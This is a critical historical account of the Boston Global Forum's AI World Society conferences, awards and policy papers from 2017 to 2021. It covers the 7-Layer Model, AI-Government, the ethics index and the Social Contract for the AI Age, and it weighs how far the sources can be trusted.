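# The Boston Global Forum's AI World Society conferences and roundtables, 2017 to 2026

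## What are these events, and how does one of them run?

The Boston Global Forum (BGF) is a think tank in Boston, Massachusetts, that holds conferences, award ceremonies and roundtables on international problems, often at Harvard University. Since December 2017 it has used these events to present the AI World Society (AIWS), a project that proposes values, norms and standards for the peaceful development of artificial intelligence. A typical conference lasts one morning and includes talks by professors and an award to a political leader.

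Four people founded the Boston Global Forum (BGF) on 12 December 2012, according to remarks by one of them that BGF published nine years later. They were Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts and the Democratic candidate for president in 1988; Nguyen Anh Tuan, the founder of the Vietnamese online newspaper VietNamNet; and two Harvard professors, Thomas Patterson, who studies politics and the press, and John Quelch, who taught business administration. The columnist King wrote in *Birth of an Institution in Boston* (2015) that in its third year the forum still had no headquarters, secretariat or paid staff, and used Patterson's office at the Harvard Kennedy School in place of a headquarters. BGF took up one topic a year: the disputes in the South and East China Seas in 2014, then cybersecurity in 2015, which it kept as a topic in later years. BGF held its first Global Cybersecurity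 Day on 12 December 2015, and it has held its winter conference on the anniversary of its founding ever since.

The Michael Dukakis Institute for Leadership and Innovation is BGF's sister organization. It began informally with a lecture at Dukakis's home in September 2015 and launched officially on 9 September 2017, according to its *History and Mission*. Dukakis chaired the board and Nguyen directed the institute. The other board members were Patterson, the MIT political scientist Nazli Choucri, the Brown University computer scientist John Savage and the Harvard psychiatrist David Silbersweig. The two organizations share their leaders and issue joint press releases, so it seldom matters which of them is named as an event's organizer.

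The institute established AIWS on 22 November 2017. *Boston Think Tank Brings Ethical AI Principles into Governance, Finance, Banking* (Weldon, 2025) reports that Dukakis traces the project to a meeting in his home that year. AIWS has never had a fully settled definition. Nguyen told the press that it was a set of ideas, norms and models open to anyone, not an organisation, while the first issue of the institute's magazine also described it as a loose cooperative of policymakers, technologists and business leaders.

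Its founders gave it two aims, to limit the harm AI could do and to promote uses that benefit society. Under these aims, the Michael Dukakis Institute listed eight things to build, including an ethical framework and standards, public services, new models of education, political solutions that use AI, and models for using AI to judge international conflicts. The list was ambitious for a group with almost no staff. *The AIWS 7-Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy* (Dukakis, Choucri and colleagues, 2018) made the first attempt to organize it, using a seven-layer scheme. The paper also names the project's main partner, the World Leadership Alliance – Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers.

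### Formats and awards

BGF holds two regular conferences a year, one in December and one in spring. The December conference marks Global Cybersecurity Day. The spring conference began before AIWS did. Nguyen counted the April 2018 conference as the third in a yearly series that addressed a report to the government hosting that year's summit of the G7, the group of large democracies. Both conferences were half-day events. BGF scheduled the December 2017 conference for 8:30 to noon and the spring conference of 22 April 2025 for 8:00 to 11:30.

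The award ceremony is part of the conference, and the recipient usually gives the keynote. John Cabot University's *JCU Institute of Future and Innovation Studies Joins High-Level Global AI Initiative* describes a December 2021 event that followed this format. Dukakis and Patterson moderated, the Speaker of the Swedish parliament received the award and gave the keynote, other speakers followed, and BGF launched a new initiative.

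Roundtables are smaller and may take place anywhere. An April 2022 roundtable on cyber-defence in the war between Russia and Ukraine was scheduled for 90 minutes, with a moderator in Italy. The Boston Global Forum advertised it for 9:00 in Boston and 14:00 in central Europe, although the time difference was six hours.

The main award has had several names. In 2015 the Boston Global Forum (BGF) named Prime Minister Shinzo Abe of Japan "World Leader in Cybersecurity" and Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany "World Leader in Peace, Security and Development". In 2018 President Sauli Niinistö of Finland received an award that BGF's *World Leader for Peace and Security Award 2018* gives two titles, one with "Security" and one with "Cybersecurity". BGF now groups them all as the World Leader for Peace and Security Award, which later went to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine. At the 2017 ceremony,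 Dukakis gave the closest thing to a definition when he said the award goes each year to an individual who has "contributed significantly to the advancement of cybersecurity". That fits Abe better than Merkel, whom BGF praised for her work on peace and development in Europe.

The second award, World Leader in AI World Society, dates from April 2018. The institute opened it to leaders in government, politics, business or technology, promised to give it yearly, and invited the public to submit nominations. The first three recipients were Angel Gurría, then head of the OECD, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

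Two sources differ on who chose the 2017 honourees. The institute's press release credits the boards of the two organisations and lists six people: Dukakis, Nguyen, Patterson, Silbersweig, Choucri and Savage. Boston Global Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Day 2017* (2017), an online magazine about the event, lists a selection committee of eight: the same six plus Joseph Nye of Harvard and Derek Reveron of the US Naval War College. Savage was himself honoured that day as "Distinguished Global Educator", and three of the eight people on the longer list were also speakers.

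### What "at Harvard" means

Most of the conferences take place at Loeb House, 17 Quincy Street, and some at the Harvard Faculty Club across the road. Loeb House was once the home of Harvard's presidents, and the club now manages it, according to Harvard Faculty Club's *Loeb House Venue*. Outsiders can hire both venues, which the club advertises as "open to all" for conferences, weddings and birthday parties.

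Under the current rules in Harvard Faculty Club's *Policies*, anyone who hires a room may not state or imply that the university is presenting or sponsoring the event, or put Harvard's name on awards. They may give the address, but all promotional material must state that the event has no affiliation with Harvard. These rules may be newer than the early conferences, but they show that an address at Loeb House is little evidence of Harvard's involvement. In a 2017 headline, BGF described Ilves as receiving his honour "at Harvard talks", which a reader could easily take to mean that Harvard had organised the talks.

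Boston Global Forum's main connection to Harvard and MIT is through the senior scholars on its boards. Its Board of Directors includes Patterson and Quelch from Harvard, and Choucri and the data scientist Alex Pentland from MIT. Nye, a former dean of Harvard's Kennedy School, sat on the Board of Thinkers, an advisory group that helps pick each year's topic. Several of these scholars did much of the speaking, but they took part as members of the Forum, and their presence does not make a conference a Harvard or MIT project.

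### The conference of 12 December 2017

The theme that morning was "Cyber-defense Strategy for a Nation". According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's agenda, Patterson introduces the event, Dukakis opens it, Bill Ottman of the social network Minds.com speaks briefly, and three experts give talks. The award and keynote come next, followed by a discussion, the announcement of AIWS, the honour for Savage and Dukakis's closing remarks. About 40 delegates attended.

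Nye asked whether states could develop norms to restrain conflict in cyberspace. He defined a norm as a collective expectation within a group of actors that, unlike a treaty, is not legally binding. He drew his evidence from efforts to control nuclear weapons. The first plan, for control through the United Nations in the 1940s, failed when the Soviet Union rejected it. Real progress began only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, with a narrow treaty on nuclear tests, then the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 and arms limits in the 1970s. States had taken about two decades to learn, and Nye said cybersecurity had been a major problem for about as long. He expected more from deals between two states than from a large global agreement, citing China's promise to the United States in September 2015 to stop stealing commercial secrets. He said he had given the same talk in China the week before.

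The agenda gave Choucri's talk the same title as the conference theme, but the institute reported that she spoke about the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide of nearly 600 pages to how international law applies to cyber operations. She complained that its length hides how its 154 rules depend on one another, and her group at MIT had redrawn them as networks that fit on a page. Reveron advised governments to know their own thresholds for acting and their adversaries' thresholds for reacting, to keep companies from launching counter-attacks, and to connect local emergency responders with national ones.

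Toomas Hendrik Ilves, president of Estonia from 2006 to 2016, then accepted the award and gave the day's most substantial talk. He argued that online security depends more on law than on technology, and that Estonia's technology was nothing special. In 2001 the country introduced a digital identity card with a chip, and it gave digital signatures legal force. It made the card compulsory because where such cards are optional, only 15 to 25 per cent of people take one, and nobody builds services for so few. Estonia keeps no central database. Each ministry holds its own records, and an exchange layer called X-Road connects them and verifies who is requesting data, so an intruder who gets in can reach only one person's data. Ilves worried less about someone reading his blood type than about someone changing it. To guard against such changes, Estonia protects critical records with a blockchain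 and keeps a copy on a server in Luxembourg that has diplomatic status.

He also disagreed with Nye, at least in part. He said a deal between Washington and Moscow on meddling would leave Europeans open to further manipulation. He wanted liberal democracies to organise their cyber-defence together wherever they are, and named New Zealand and Estonia as examples.

AI barely came up that morning. Nguyen announced AIWS near the end, and the institute's long report covers the announcement in one sentence.

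### The first roundtables

The first AIWS roundtable followed the same day. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies, spoke to a group that included Ilves, the AI pioneer Patrick Winston and the Google researcher Ian Goodfellow. His full talk is in the magazine that Nguyen introduced in *Shaping Futures Magazine to Focus on Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*. Tegmark pictured human tasks as a landscape and machines' ability as a rising sea. Chess and arithmetic had long been under water, and researchers disagreed about whether the sea would cover the peaks.

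Tegmark argued that people learned from their mistakes with earlier technologies, inventing the fire extinguisher after fire and seat belts after cars. With a powerful enough technology, even one mistake may be too many, so safety work has to come first, as it did for the moon landings. He therefore asked for a treaty to stigmatize AI weapons, wide sharing of the wealth AI creates, and public money for safety research. He did not ask anyone to slow AI down, which he called "both unrealistic and undesirable". Only a summary of the discussion afterwards remains. Most participants agreed that AI needs clear goals and ethics and would affect jobs and democracy, and Ilves raised the responsibility of companies that cut jobs.

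A "roundtable" could also be a conversation between two people. In one, Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab, then a fellow of the institute, talked with Dukakis about Rahwan's 2016 research on self-driving cars. People approved of cars that would minimise total harm in an unavoidable crash, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred their own car to protect its passengers no matter what. Rahwan concluded from this, and from machines' ability to learn, that machines need certificates or standards, and a social contract in a form they can process.

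The meeting in Tokyo on 2 April 2018 was larger and included engineers, company heads, a journalist and a former ambassador. Nguyen presented the seven layers. Kazuo Yano of Hitachi, the keynote speaker, argued for experiment over standardisation and thought that AI would replace rules sooner than it replaced labour. His view is hard to reconcile with a project meant to write standards, though the report of the meeting presents it as support for the layer on standards. Shunji Yanai, a judge of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, agreed to advise on an international AI court. Masahiro Fukuhara, the head of an education and recruitment company, voiced concern about both the court and the idea of "AI politics", but the report does not record his reasons.

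### How far to trust the record

Nearly everything known about these events comes from BGF and its sister institute. Agendas record what was planned, and speakers may depart from the plan, as Choucri did. The title of Ilves's award also varies between sources. It is "World Leader in Cybersecurity" in the agenda and in Dukakis's remarks at the ceremony, but "World Leader in Artificial Intelligence and International Cybersecurity" in the press release afterwards. Boston Global Forum's *World Leader for Peace and Security Award 2017* later gave it a third name. Ilves almost certainly received the award under the first title. The Baltic Times' *Former Estonian president Ilves to receive World Leader in Cybersecurity Award* (2017), one of the few outside reports, also uses that title, but it appeared two days before the event and took much of its wording from BGF.

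Summaries written after an event need checking against the transcript, where one exists. According to the press release, X-Road saves every Estonian 240 working hours a year. In the transcript, the figure comes from a short film that Ilves played, and it refers to the hours saved across the whole country during the film. The release also gives the growth in computer power as 3.5 billion times in 25 years, but Ilves said 8.4 million times in 35 years. The magazine's introduction to his speech calls X-Road "centralized", though he argued the opposite. The same issue describes the conference of 25 April 2018 as upcoming on one page and as past on another.

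The transcripts have their own errors, but most are harmless, such as "closet Vicient" for "Clausewitzian". Editing is a more serious problem, because the Michael Dukakis Institute also published Tegmark's talk as an interview, with questions inserted before sentences from the speech. A reader who saw only that version would think someone had asked him those questions.

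## What was presented at the conferences of 2018 and 2019?

AI had barely come up in December 2017, but it filled the programme in April 2018. BGF held four regular conferences at Harvard in 2018 and 2019, one each April and December.

### April 2018 and the seven layers

The first of the four conferences met at the Harvard Faculty Club on 25 April 2018 and spent most of the morning on ethical rules for AI. According to the agenda (Boston Global Forum, 2018), David Alward, Canada's consul general in Boston, gave the first talk after Dukakis's welcome because Canada was hosting the G7 that year. Vaira Vike-Freiberga, a former president of Latvia who led the Club de Madrid, spoke by video. Max Tegmark and the computer scientist John Savage shared twenty minutes on ethical frameworks, but the agenda does not include their arguments. Walter Langelaar then presented SAM, a program from New Zealand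 that he had co-founded, which the organisers called the world's first AI politician.

Ángel Gurría, the Mexican secretary-general of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets policy standards, received the first World Leader in AI World Society award. He sent a video, and Emilio Rabasa, Mexico's consul general in Boston, accepted the award for him, according to Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Standards and Practice Committee*.

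The main document that day was the 7-Layer Model, which David Silbersweig was scheduled to explain. Dukakis and colleagues set out the layers as follows.

1. Charter and principles. Any object with the characteristics of AI counts as an "AI Citizen". It may not endanger people's health, safety, dignity or freedom, or break the laws and social norms of the place where it operates. Its design must be open enough for people to check this, and it must pass regular audits.
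2. Ethical frameworks. AI must behave ethically by normal human standards and conform to the ethics codes of the United Nations and UNESCO. It must be honest, respect privacy and nature, promote tolerance, and serve only people and governments that are themselves ethical.
3. Standards. A committee writes standards for the people who develop AI, covering data and accountability among other things. It works with governments, companies and universities, which bear the final responsibility.
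4. Laws. AIWS advises political leaders on turning the first three layers into legislation.
5. International agreements. Treaties and conventions carry the ethics, standards and laws to the rest of the world, because even one state that used AI maliciously could be a serious threat.
6. Public services and policymaking. AI gives political leaders data, evaluations and suggestions, but humans still lead.
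7. Business applications. AIWS works with companies on best practices for products such as self-driving cars and home assistants.

The first five layers form a sequence. Principles and ethics lead to technical standards, governments write all three into law, and treaties spread those laws internationally. The last two layers are areas in which people would apply the rules. The second and fifth layers are hard to reconcile, because AI may not serve an unethical government, but the treaties need every government's consent, and nobody is assigned to decide which governments are ethical. The term "AI Citizen" is also very broad, covering both spam filters and humanoid robots. AI Citizens have duties but almost no rights, apart from some protection against other AI Citizens.

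The paper acknowledged that people's goals and values conflict, and called the model "aspirational and even idealistic". It still promised that all seven layers would be complete by 20 February 2020, and named future users that included an AIWS court, an AIWS university and AIWS public transportation. A new Standards and Practice Committee was responsible for much of the work. Its 24 members included Tegmark, Ian Goodfellow, the economist Jason Furman and the privacy advocate Marc Rotenberg, and its tasks ranged from collecting information on threats to auditing how people create AI. The paper did not explain what would oblige a company to give the committee access.

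Their two examples of AI in policymaking, SAM and GROW360, were thin. GROW360 came from the company of Masahiro Fukuhara, who had voiced doubts about "AI politics" in Tokyo three weeks earlier.

Under the fifth layer, the authors made their one concrete request to the G7, that its leaders sign an agreement banning autonomous AI weapons and requiring states to develop AI only for peaceful purposes. Read literally, the second half would rule out all military AI, not just autonomous weapons.

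### A peace treaty and a plan for government

The committee was also to work with the United Nations towards an "AI Peace Treaty" modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which prohibits making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *MDI and BGF cooperate with world leaders to draft AI Peace Treaty* announced a roundtable on the treaty for 4 June 2018, with Dukakis as host. The notice does not name the world leaders mentioned in its headline. It describes the treaty as separate from AIWS and, a few lines later, as something to build through AIWS. A newsletter from that summer, the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Investment in AI in India can help move the whole field ahead*, reports that Dukakis, Nguyen and Patterson had discussed the treaty's "key parts", including AI weapons and the roles of the UN, the OECD countries and the largest AI companies. It does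 not say whether they did so at the roundtable. Neither document contains draft text, so the treaty seems to have been little more than a proposal.

By August Dukakis was using a different comparison. In an Associated Press interview carried by the Daily Hampshire Gazette, he described the project's proposal as a UN body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would pursue agreements to keep AI to constructive uses. This is arguably a better model than the chemical weapons treaty, which bans a class of weapons. AI has many civilian uses, and the atomic agency inspects a technology that states may keep for civilian use. Inspectors would still need a way to tell peaceful AI programs from military ones, which Dukakis did not offer.

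The other product of that summer, a short paper dated 25 June, was more detailed. *The concept of AI-government* (Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes "AI-Government" from e-government, which uses information technology to make public agencies work better. AI-Government would use AI to help make decisions across all the critical functions of the state, including the evaluation of public officials. Its core would be a National Decision Making and Data Center in the office of the president or prime minister. The centre would collect and analyse data from ministries, provinces, cities, villages and schools, and use it to guide decisions and run automated services. The paper lists nine areas of service, from health care to public housing, and proposes AI hospitals and AI schools for remote and mountainous regions. Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues insist that the centre would inform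 human government, not replace it.

They also want rules for collecting data from the "Party Office" and the National Assembly. They name no country, but "Party Office" fits a one-party state such as Vietnam, where Nguyen had made his career, better than it fits most G7 members. In any country, such a centre would give the head of government a great deal of information about officials, legislators and perhaps rivals. The paper provides for feedback from civil society, but it contains nothing on privacy, the courts, or who may see the data, which is a serious gap for a project about democracy.

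Patterson, one of the four authors, said in the Associated Press interview that government records are hard to combine because agencies collect data in different forms and some of their software is very old. Dukakis added that machines would never run a government, because too many decisions involve values. Asked whether anyone could teach AI to be ethical, he laughed and thought it unlikely. This is hard to reconcile with the second layer of his model, unless "ethical behaviour" there means only that the designers have kept the machine within limits.

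The organisers introduced AI-Government on 20 September 2018, at an extra afternoon conference held jointly with AI World, a business that ran AI trade events. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Highlights of the AIWS Conference 2018* (2018) lists talks by Joseph Nye on norms for AI and by the roboticist Matthias Scheutz on keeping robots safe. At the same event, the organisers also introduced an index of governments, which became the main document of the December conference.

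### December 2018 and the index of governments

Global Cybersecurity Day, held at Loeb House on 12 December 2018, focused on using AI against disinformation. President Sauli Niinistö of Finland received the main award and gave the keynote online. Taro Kono, then Japan's foreign minister, also spoke online, as did Liam Byrne, a British member of parliament and his party's spokesman on digital policy, who gave the first "AI World Society Distinguished Lecture". The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Highlights from The Global Cybersecurity Day 2018* (2018) gives little detail of what the three men argued. It reports in one sentence that they described the current situation and urged the public to protect itself online. A researcher from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies the media, explained how to define and classify false information. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Agenda of Global Cybersecurity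 Day, December 12, 2018 at Harvard* (2018) also lists Pradeep Atrey, who co-directed a privacy and security laboratory at the University at Albany.

Thomas Creely, an ethicist at the US Naval War College, then presented a report on AI ethics for its ten authors. The report, Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *AIWS Report about AI Ethics*, proposes a Government AIWS Ethics and Practices Index, meant to measure how far a government's work on AI honours human values and puts the technology to good use. The authors sort what they would assess under four headings:

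- Transparency: whether the government promotes openness about data, algorithms and the purposes of AI.
- Regulation: whether laws make public agencies and private companies use AI responsibly, and stop the government from using it against political opponents.
- Promotion: whether the government invests in beneficial AI and stays out of harmful uses such as autonomous weapons, propaganda and social control.
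- Implementation: whether the government carries out its own rules, respects international law, and works with universities, companies and non-profit groups.

The ban on using AI against political opponents is the kind of safeguard that the AI-Government paper lacked six months earlier.

However, the index was unfinished as a measure. It had no scale, no weights for its categories and no procedure for turning a law or a budget into a number. Some of its criteria are open questions, such as "What are the core ethical values of AI to be?" Governments would be judged "by the standards of the moment", and more would be expected of them later. This is fair to governments that were only starting, but a country could improve its laws and still get a lower score, and readers could not compare one year with another unless the changing standard was also published.

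An appendix describes AI policy in the G7 countries, Russia, China, India and the European Union. It is a useful digest for its date. For example, it records Canada's C$125 million research strategy and puts Russia's yearly spending on AI at about $12.5 million. It relies partly on existing surveys of national strategies and assigns no scores.

The scores were probably not published in 2018 or 2019. According to the institute's account of 12 December, Creely published the index that day, but he presented a set of criteria. The authors promised the index for 25 April 2019. For that day, the organisers listed an "AI Government Index" as one part of a new paper, but neither the agenda nor the reports on the conference mention a score or a ranking. In November 2020 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, then part of the institute, ranked 30 countries in an index with a different name. Boston Global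 Forum's *The AI Social Contract Index, A New Report That Ranks AI Policies* (2020) presents this as the first global ranking of its kind, which makes it unlikely that the organisation had published scores before.

### April 2019 and AI in government

The conference of 25 April 2019, again at Loeb House, was about the role of AI in government. France was to host the G7 that summer, so Arnaud Mentré, the French consul general in Boston, gave a keynote on France's view of AI and the summit. Patterson introduced the AIWS–G7 Summit Initiative, and Mentré received it for his government. Boston Global Forum's *AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative submitted to the French Government* (2019) lists the initiative's three parts: AI-Government, "AI-Citizen" and the index.

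Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative 2019*, argued that the debate about AI had focused on jobs and largely neglected what AI could do for government. They addressed the G7 because its members led in technology and also respected democracy and individual rights. The idea of "AI-Citizen" was new and had almost nothing to do with the AI Citizens of 2018, which were machines that had to obey rules. Patterson explained in Washington that June that the citizen was now a person. He argued that better public services help people only as recipients of what government does, whereas AI could also give them more power and make them more responsible for their actions. Boston Global Forum gives no example of how this would work.

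The key messages in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Prof. Thomas Patterson will present the AI World Society* (2019) also warn that AI may concentrate power and subordinate individuals to decisions made by machines, a danger the AI-Government paper did not mention. But the request to the G7 was weaker than before. The key messages urge the G7 countries "to assume leadership on these issues" rather than to agree to ban weapons, and a government could accept that request without changing anything it does.

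Paul Nemitz, a principal adviser in the European Commission's justice department who co-wrote the Initiative, spoke on legal concepts for AI, the fourth layer of the model. Boston Global Forum's *AIWS-G7 Summit Conference introduces AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative and Legal Concepts for AI* (2019) reports a lively discussion with Harvard and MIT professors, including Neil Gershenfeld of MIT, but does not describe the concepts. The work on law had still not gone beyond principles ten months before the deadline for all seven layers.

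Vint Cerf, who had helped to invent the internet and had worked at Google since 2005, received the year's World Leader in AI World Society award and gave a speech. In remarks published by Boston Global Forum (2019), Dukakis praised him mainly for his part in inventing the internet, for helping to found the bodies that set its standards and coordinate its names and numbers, and for supporting net neutrality and wider broadband. Only a few lines of the remarks are about AI, and in them Dukakis calls Cerf a leading voice on using it for society's collective interests.

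### December 2019 and trusted data

The last of the four conferences, on 12 December 2019, was again about cybersecurity. This account is based on the agenda, Boston Global Forum's *The BGF Global Cybersecurity Day Symposium for 2019* (2019), so it describes only what was planned for the morning. Kono, who had become defence minister, was to speak on trusted data for the Japanese government, and Alex Pentland of MIT on building an AI World Society of trusted data. Nazli Choucri was to speak on the cybersafety part of a "social contract" that the organisers were drafting for 2020. The agenda lists no new report.

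The World Leader for Peace and Security Award went to Vike-Freiberga. As president of Latvia from 1999 to 2007, she was an obvious candidate. But she also co-chaired AIWS activities with Dukakis, belonged to BGF's Board of Thinkers and had co-written the Initiative of that April, so the award is poor evidence of outside recognition for AIWS.

### What reached the G7

In the two recorded deliveries, Dukakis gave the 2018 report to Alward and the 2019 Initiative to Mentré, both at Harvard before the summits. A consul general represents a government in a foreign city and can forward papers to the capital, but BGF's accounts do not show that either man did so, or that anyone preparing the Charlevoix or Biarritz summit read them. Think tanks also had a collective route to the leaders. Researchers from every G7 country met in Quebec shortly before the 2018 summit and issued Think7's *The T7/I7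 Quebec Declaration on Global Governance and the Challenges of Complexity* (2018). BGF had delivered its report to Alward separately, a month earlier.

Boston Global Forum's *AI World Society* (2024) makes the connection to the G7 sound closer than it was by calling the two April conferences the "BGF-G7 Summit 2018" and the "AIWS-G7 Summit 2019". Both were BGF's own events, and no head of a G7 government spoke at either.

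No document from the 2018 or 2019 summit is known to cite either paper. This is weak evidence that the papers had no influence, because leaders' statements rarely credit the papers their officials have read. In October 2018, four months after the summit in Canada, *AI World Society and AI-Government* (Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) still called on G7 leaders to sign the agreement on AI weapons, so they had not met the 2018 request at the summit.

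The one personal link between BGF and the G7 was Gurría, the OECD's secretary-general, whom BGF had honoured in 2018. He met with the leaders who issued the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), but there is no evidence that he raised AIWS there. A resemblance between BGF's ideas and the G7's would also be weak evidence of influence, since the G7 began working on AI first. The Center for AI and Digital Policy traces the G7's work on AI to 2016, before AIWS existed, when Japan's communications minister proposed international rules to keep AI networks under human control and to protect dignity and privacy.

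## How did the events turn to a social contract and an international accord, 2020 to 2023?

BGF wrote its 2018 and 2019 papers mainly for the G7. In 2020 it began writing for the whole world. It first wrote a social contract that gave duties to all governments, companies and citizens, then drafted an accord that would turn those duties into an agreement between states.

### A Boston meeting that moved online

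Work on the contract began before the pandemic. BGF scheduled a discussion of a "Social Contract 2020" for 23 September 2019 at the Harvard Faculty Club, with Alex Pentland as keynote speaker, and planned a larger meeting with the Club de Madrid for the next spring. Club de Madrid's press note *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* describes a roundtable of about 50 people at Harvard on 28 April 2020 and a public session at MIT the next day. The organisers credited Nguyen Van Tuong, the chairman of a Vietnamese company, with making the meeting possible, and he was later one of the opening speakers.

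Covid-19 forced the organisers to change their plan twice. They first moved the meeting to 16–18 September, still face to face in Boston, and started a preliminary discussion online on 28 April, according to Michael Dukakis Institute's *Aiws.Net Hosts the Policy Discussion on Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* (2020). Andreas Norlén, the speaker of the Swedish parliament, addressed an online summit that day and, in his speech, *AIWS Summit 2020* (2020), regretted that he could not be there in person. By late July the organisers had given up on Boston because of distancing rules. Boston Global Forum's *WLA-CdM and BGF will co-organize a Virtual Conference in September 2020* (2020) announced that 20 former presidents and prime ministers would join online. The final report, Club de Madrid's *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* (2020), names eight as speakers, though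 others may have listened.

The award for leadership on AI also went ahead without a public gathering, as far as the record shows. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, received it for his mathematical methods of telling cause from correlation. Boston Global Forum's *Professor Judea Pearl and the Causal Revolution* (2020), posted on 29 March, already described him as the 2020 honouree. The Michael Dukakis Institute's press release, *UCLA Professor Judea Pearl Is Named 2020 World Leader*, quotes his acceptance but describes no ceremony. Dukakis said he hoped governments would use Pearl's causal models when they made decisions.

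### The Social Contract for the AI Age

Version 1.0 of the contract was published on 5 May 2020 with seven named authors. *A New Social Contract in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues, 2020) extends the eighteenth-century idea of an agreement among the members of a society to relations among states, companies and individuals. One of the seven was Nghia Trong Pham, listed in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Framework For Social Contract 2020* as a deputy head of the law department at Vietnam's National Assembly Office.

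The final text, AI World Society's *Social Contract for the AI Age* (2020), is dated 9 September 2020 and has ten signatories: Dukakis, Vaira Vike-Freiberga, Vint Cerf, Nazli Choucri, Nguyen, Thomas Patterson, Pentland, David Silbersweig, Marc Rotenberg and Zlatko Lagumdžija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina. Pham is not among them. "Latvia" appears beside Vike-Freiberga's name and "Bosnia and Herzegovina" beside Lagumdžija's, but both had left office and neither signed on behalf of a state. The MIT repository's record of Dukakis, Vīķe-Freiberga and colleagues (2020), *Social Contract for the AI Age*, lists the same ten people as authors.

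The contract divides society into five "power centers" and gives each of them a role:

- Governments run their AI policies honestly and openly, and allow audits of how they use AI. They pass laws to make AI benefit society, let communities control their own data, provide a safety net, and reward citizens who use AI for good.
- Companies accept independent audits and adopt common standards and rules on data ownership, with penalties for breaking them. They would also have incentives to do business only with companies and countries that uphold the contract.
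- Citizens have rights to privacy, control of their data, unrestricted access to the internet, education about AI, political participation and a fair trial. In return, they may not hack or spread disinformation or online hate, and they must pay taxes and supply essential data, such as answers to a census.
- Civil society organisations monitor governments and companies, and help people pool their data in cooperatives.
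- AI assistants help everyone comply with the standards, under the control of the communities that use them.

The last entry, software, is puzzling. The contract is meant to balance power among all five groups, but it does not explain how software could accept duties or what power software should hold against a government.

The paper compares the contract to TCP/IP, the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the internet, which Cerf helped to design. TCP/IP lets very different networks connect through a few common rules, and the contract is meant to do the same for very different governments. But a computer that ignores TCP/IP cannot communicate over the internet, while a government that ignored the contract could carry on trading and negotiating as before. The nearest thing to an automatic penalty is "Supply Chain 2020", the plan for companies to deal only with others that uphold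 the contract. This would hurt an outsider only after a large part of the world economy had joined.

Deliberate enforcement would fall to a proposed Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance, "the global authority to enforce" the contract. Version 1.0 names eight countries that should join first: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, India, Australia and Japan. The September text drops the list. Neither version explains how the alliance would admit members, take decisions or impose penalties. Both also call for a United Nations convention on AI and a UN agency, but neither explains how an alliance of democracies would share authority with the UN, which includes most of the world's other governments.

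The plan to monitor compliance would evaluate governments, companies and individuals by their contribution to "norms, standards, common values" and international law. Governments would recognise a person's good works as a kind of value that the person could exchange for money, products or services. The aim was probably to reward volunteers, but somebody would have to collect and judge a great deal of information about people's conduct. It is hard to see how to do that while respecting the right to privacy set out a few pages earlier.

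In their concept note for the Club de Madrid meeting, which the Michael Dukakis Institute published, the organisers also acknowledged that giving companies and other private groups a share in making policy weakens democracy. Most such participants pursue private interests and do not answer to the public, and only a small share of those with a stake take part. The organisers concluded that governments must involve technology companies anyway, because the companies have the money and the technical knowledge, and asked how to do so while protecting the mandate of elected officials. The contract gives companies duties but does not explain how to do this.

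### What the September meeting made of it

Patterson presented the contract on 16 September 2020, the first day of the online meeting, according to Boston Global Forum's *The Social Contract for the Age AI was officially launched* (2020). He argued that AI could make governments more responsive, but that the data they collect to do so could also help them control their citizens. He said a new contract therefore had to set limits.

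Enforcement came up several times in the panels that followed. Nam Pham, an assistant secretary in the Massachusetts government, wanted a contract that would bind people and places that do not share its values. Paul Nemitz of the European Commission called enforcement the core question. He thought a global mechanism at the UN was a noble hope and worth working for, but warned that there are very few historical examples. Jerry Jones, an executive at the data company LiveRamp, said that governments move much more slowly than technology, and that very large companies may set their own rules if democracies do not keep up.

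Nguyen presented AIWS City, a virtual city that would put the contract into practice. Its residents would earn AIWS Reward, an exchangeable digital currency on a blockchain, and the city would recognise social contributions as well as products and services. Vike-Freiberga welcomed better feedback between governments and citizens, but said that governments must still deliver basic goods and that humans, not machines, must govern.

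### From the contract to an accord

On 12 December 2020 BGF gave its World Leader for Peace and Security Award to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She accepted it remotely, and Michael Dukakis Institute's *Honoring President von der Leyen at AI and Democratic Values* (2020) places her speech in Brussels. She argued that people will accept AI in decisions about jobs or pensions only if they can understand those decisions, and if the system respects their legal rights as a human official must. She therefore wanted outsiders to be able to examine such systems and humans to oversee them. She also said the EU was proposing a transatlantic agreement on AI as a blueprint for wider standards, but she did not mention the Social Contract.

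Six weeks later BGF proposed an agreement of its own. Boston Global Forum's *Annoucement of the Artificial Intelligence International Accord Initiative* (2021), of 25 January, lists three goals: to build consensus on a framework for the accord, to set up the Democratic Alliance, and to create a system for recording violations by governments and businesses. An early notice for the first panel, Boston Global Forum's *Governor Michael Dukakis will speak about AI International Accord*, refers to "punishing" violators. A later notice, Boston Global Forum's *Douglas Frantz will moderate the AI International Accord Panel*, uses "sanctioning" instead and adds non-profit groups to the possible targets.

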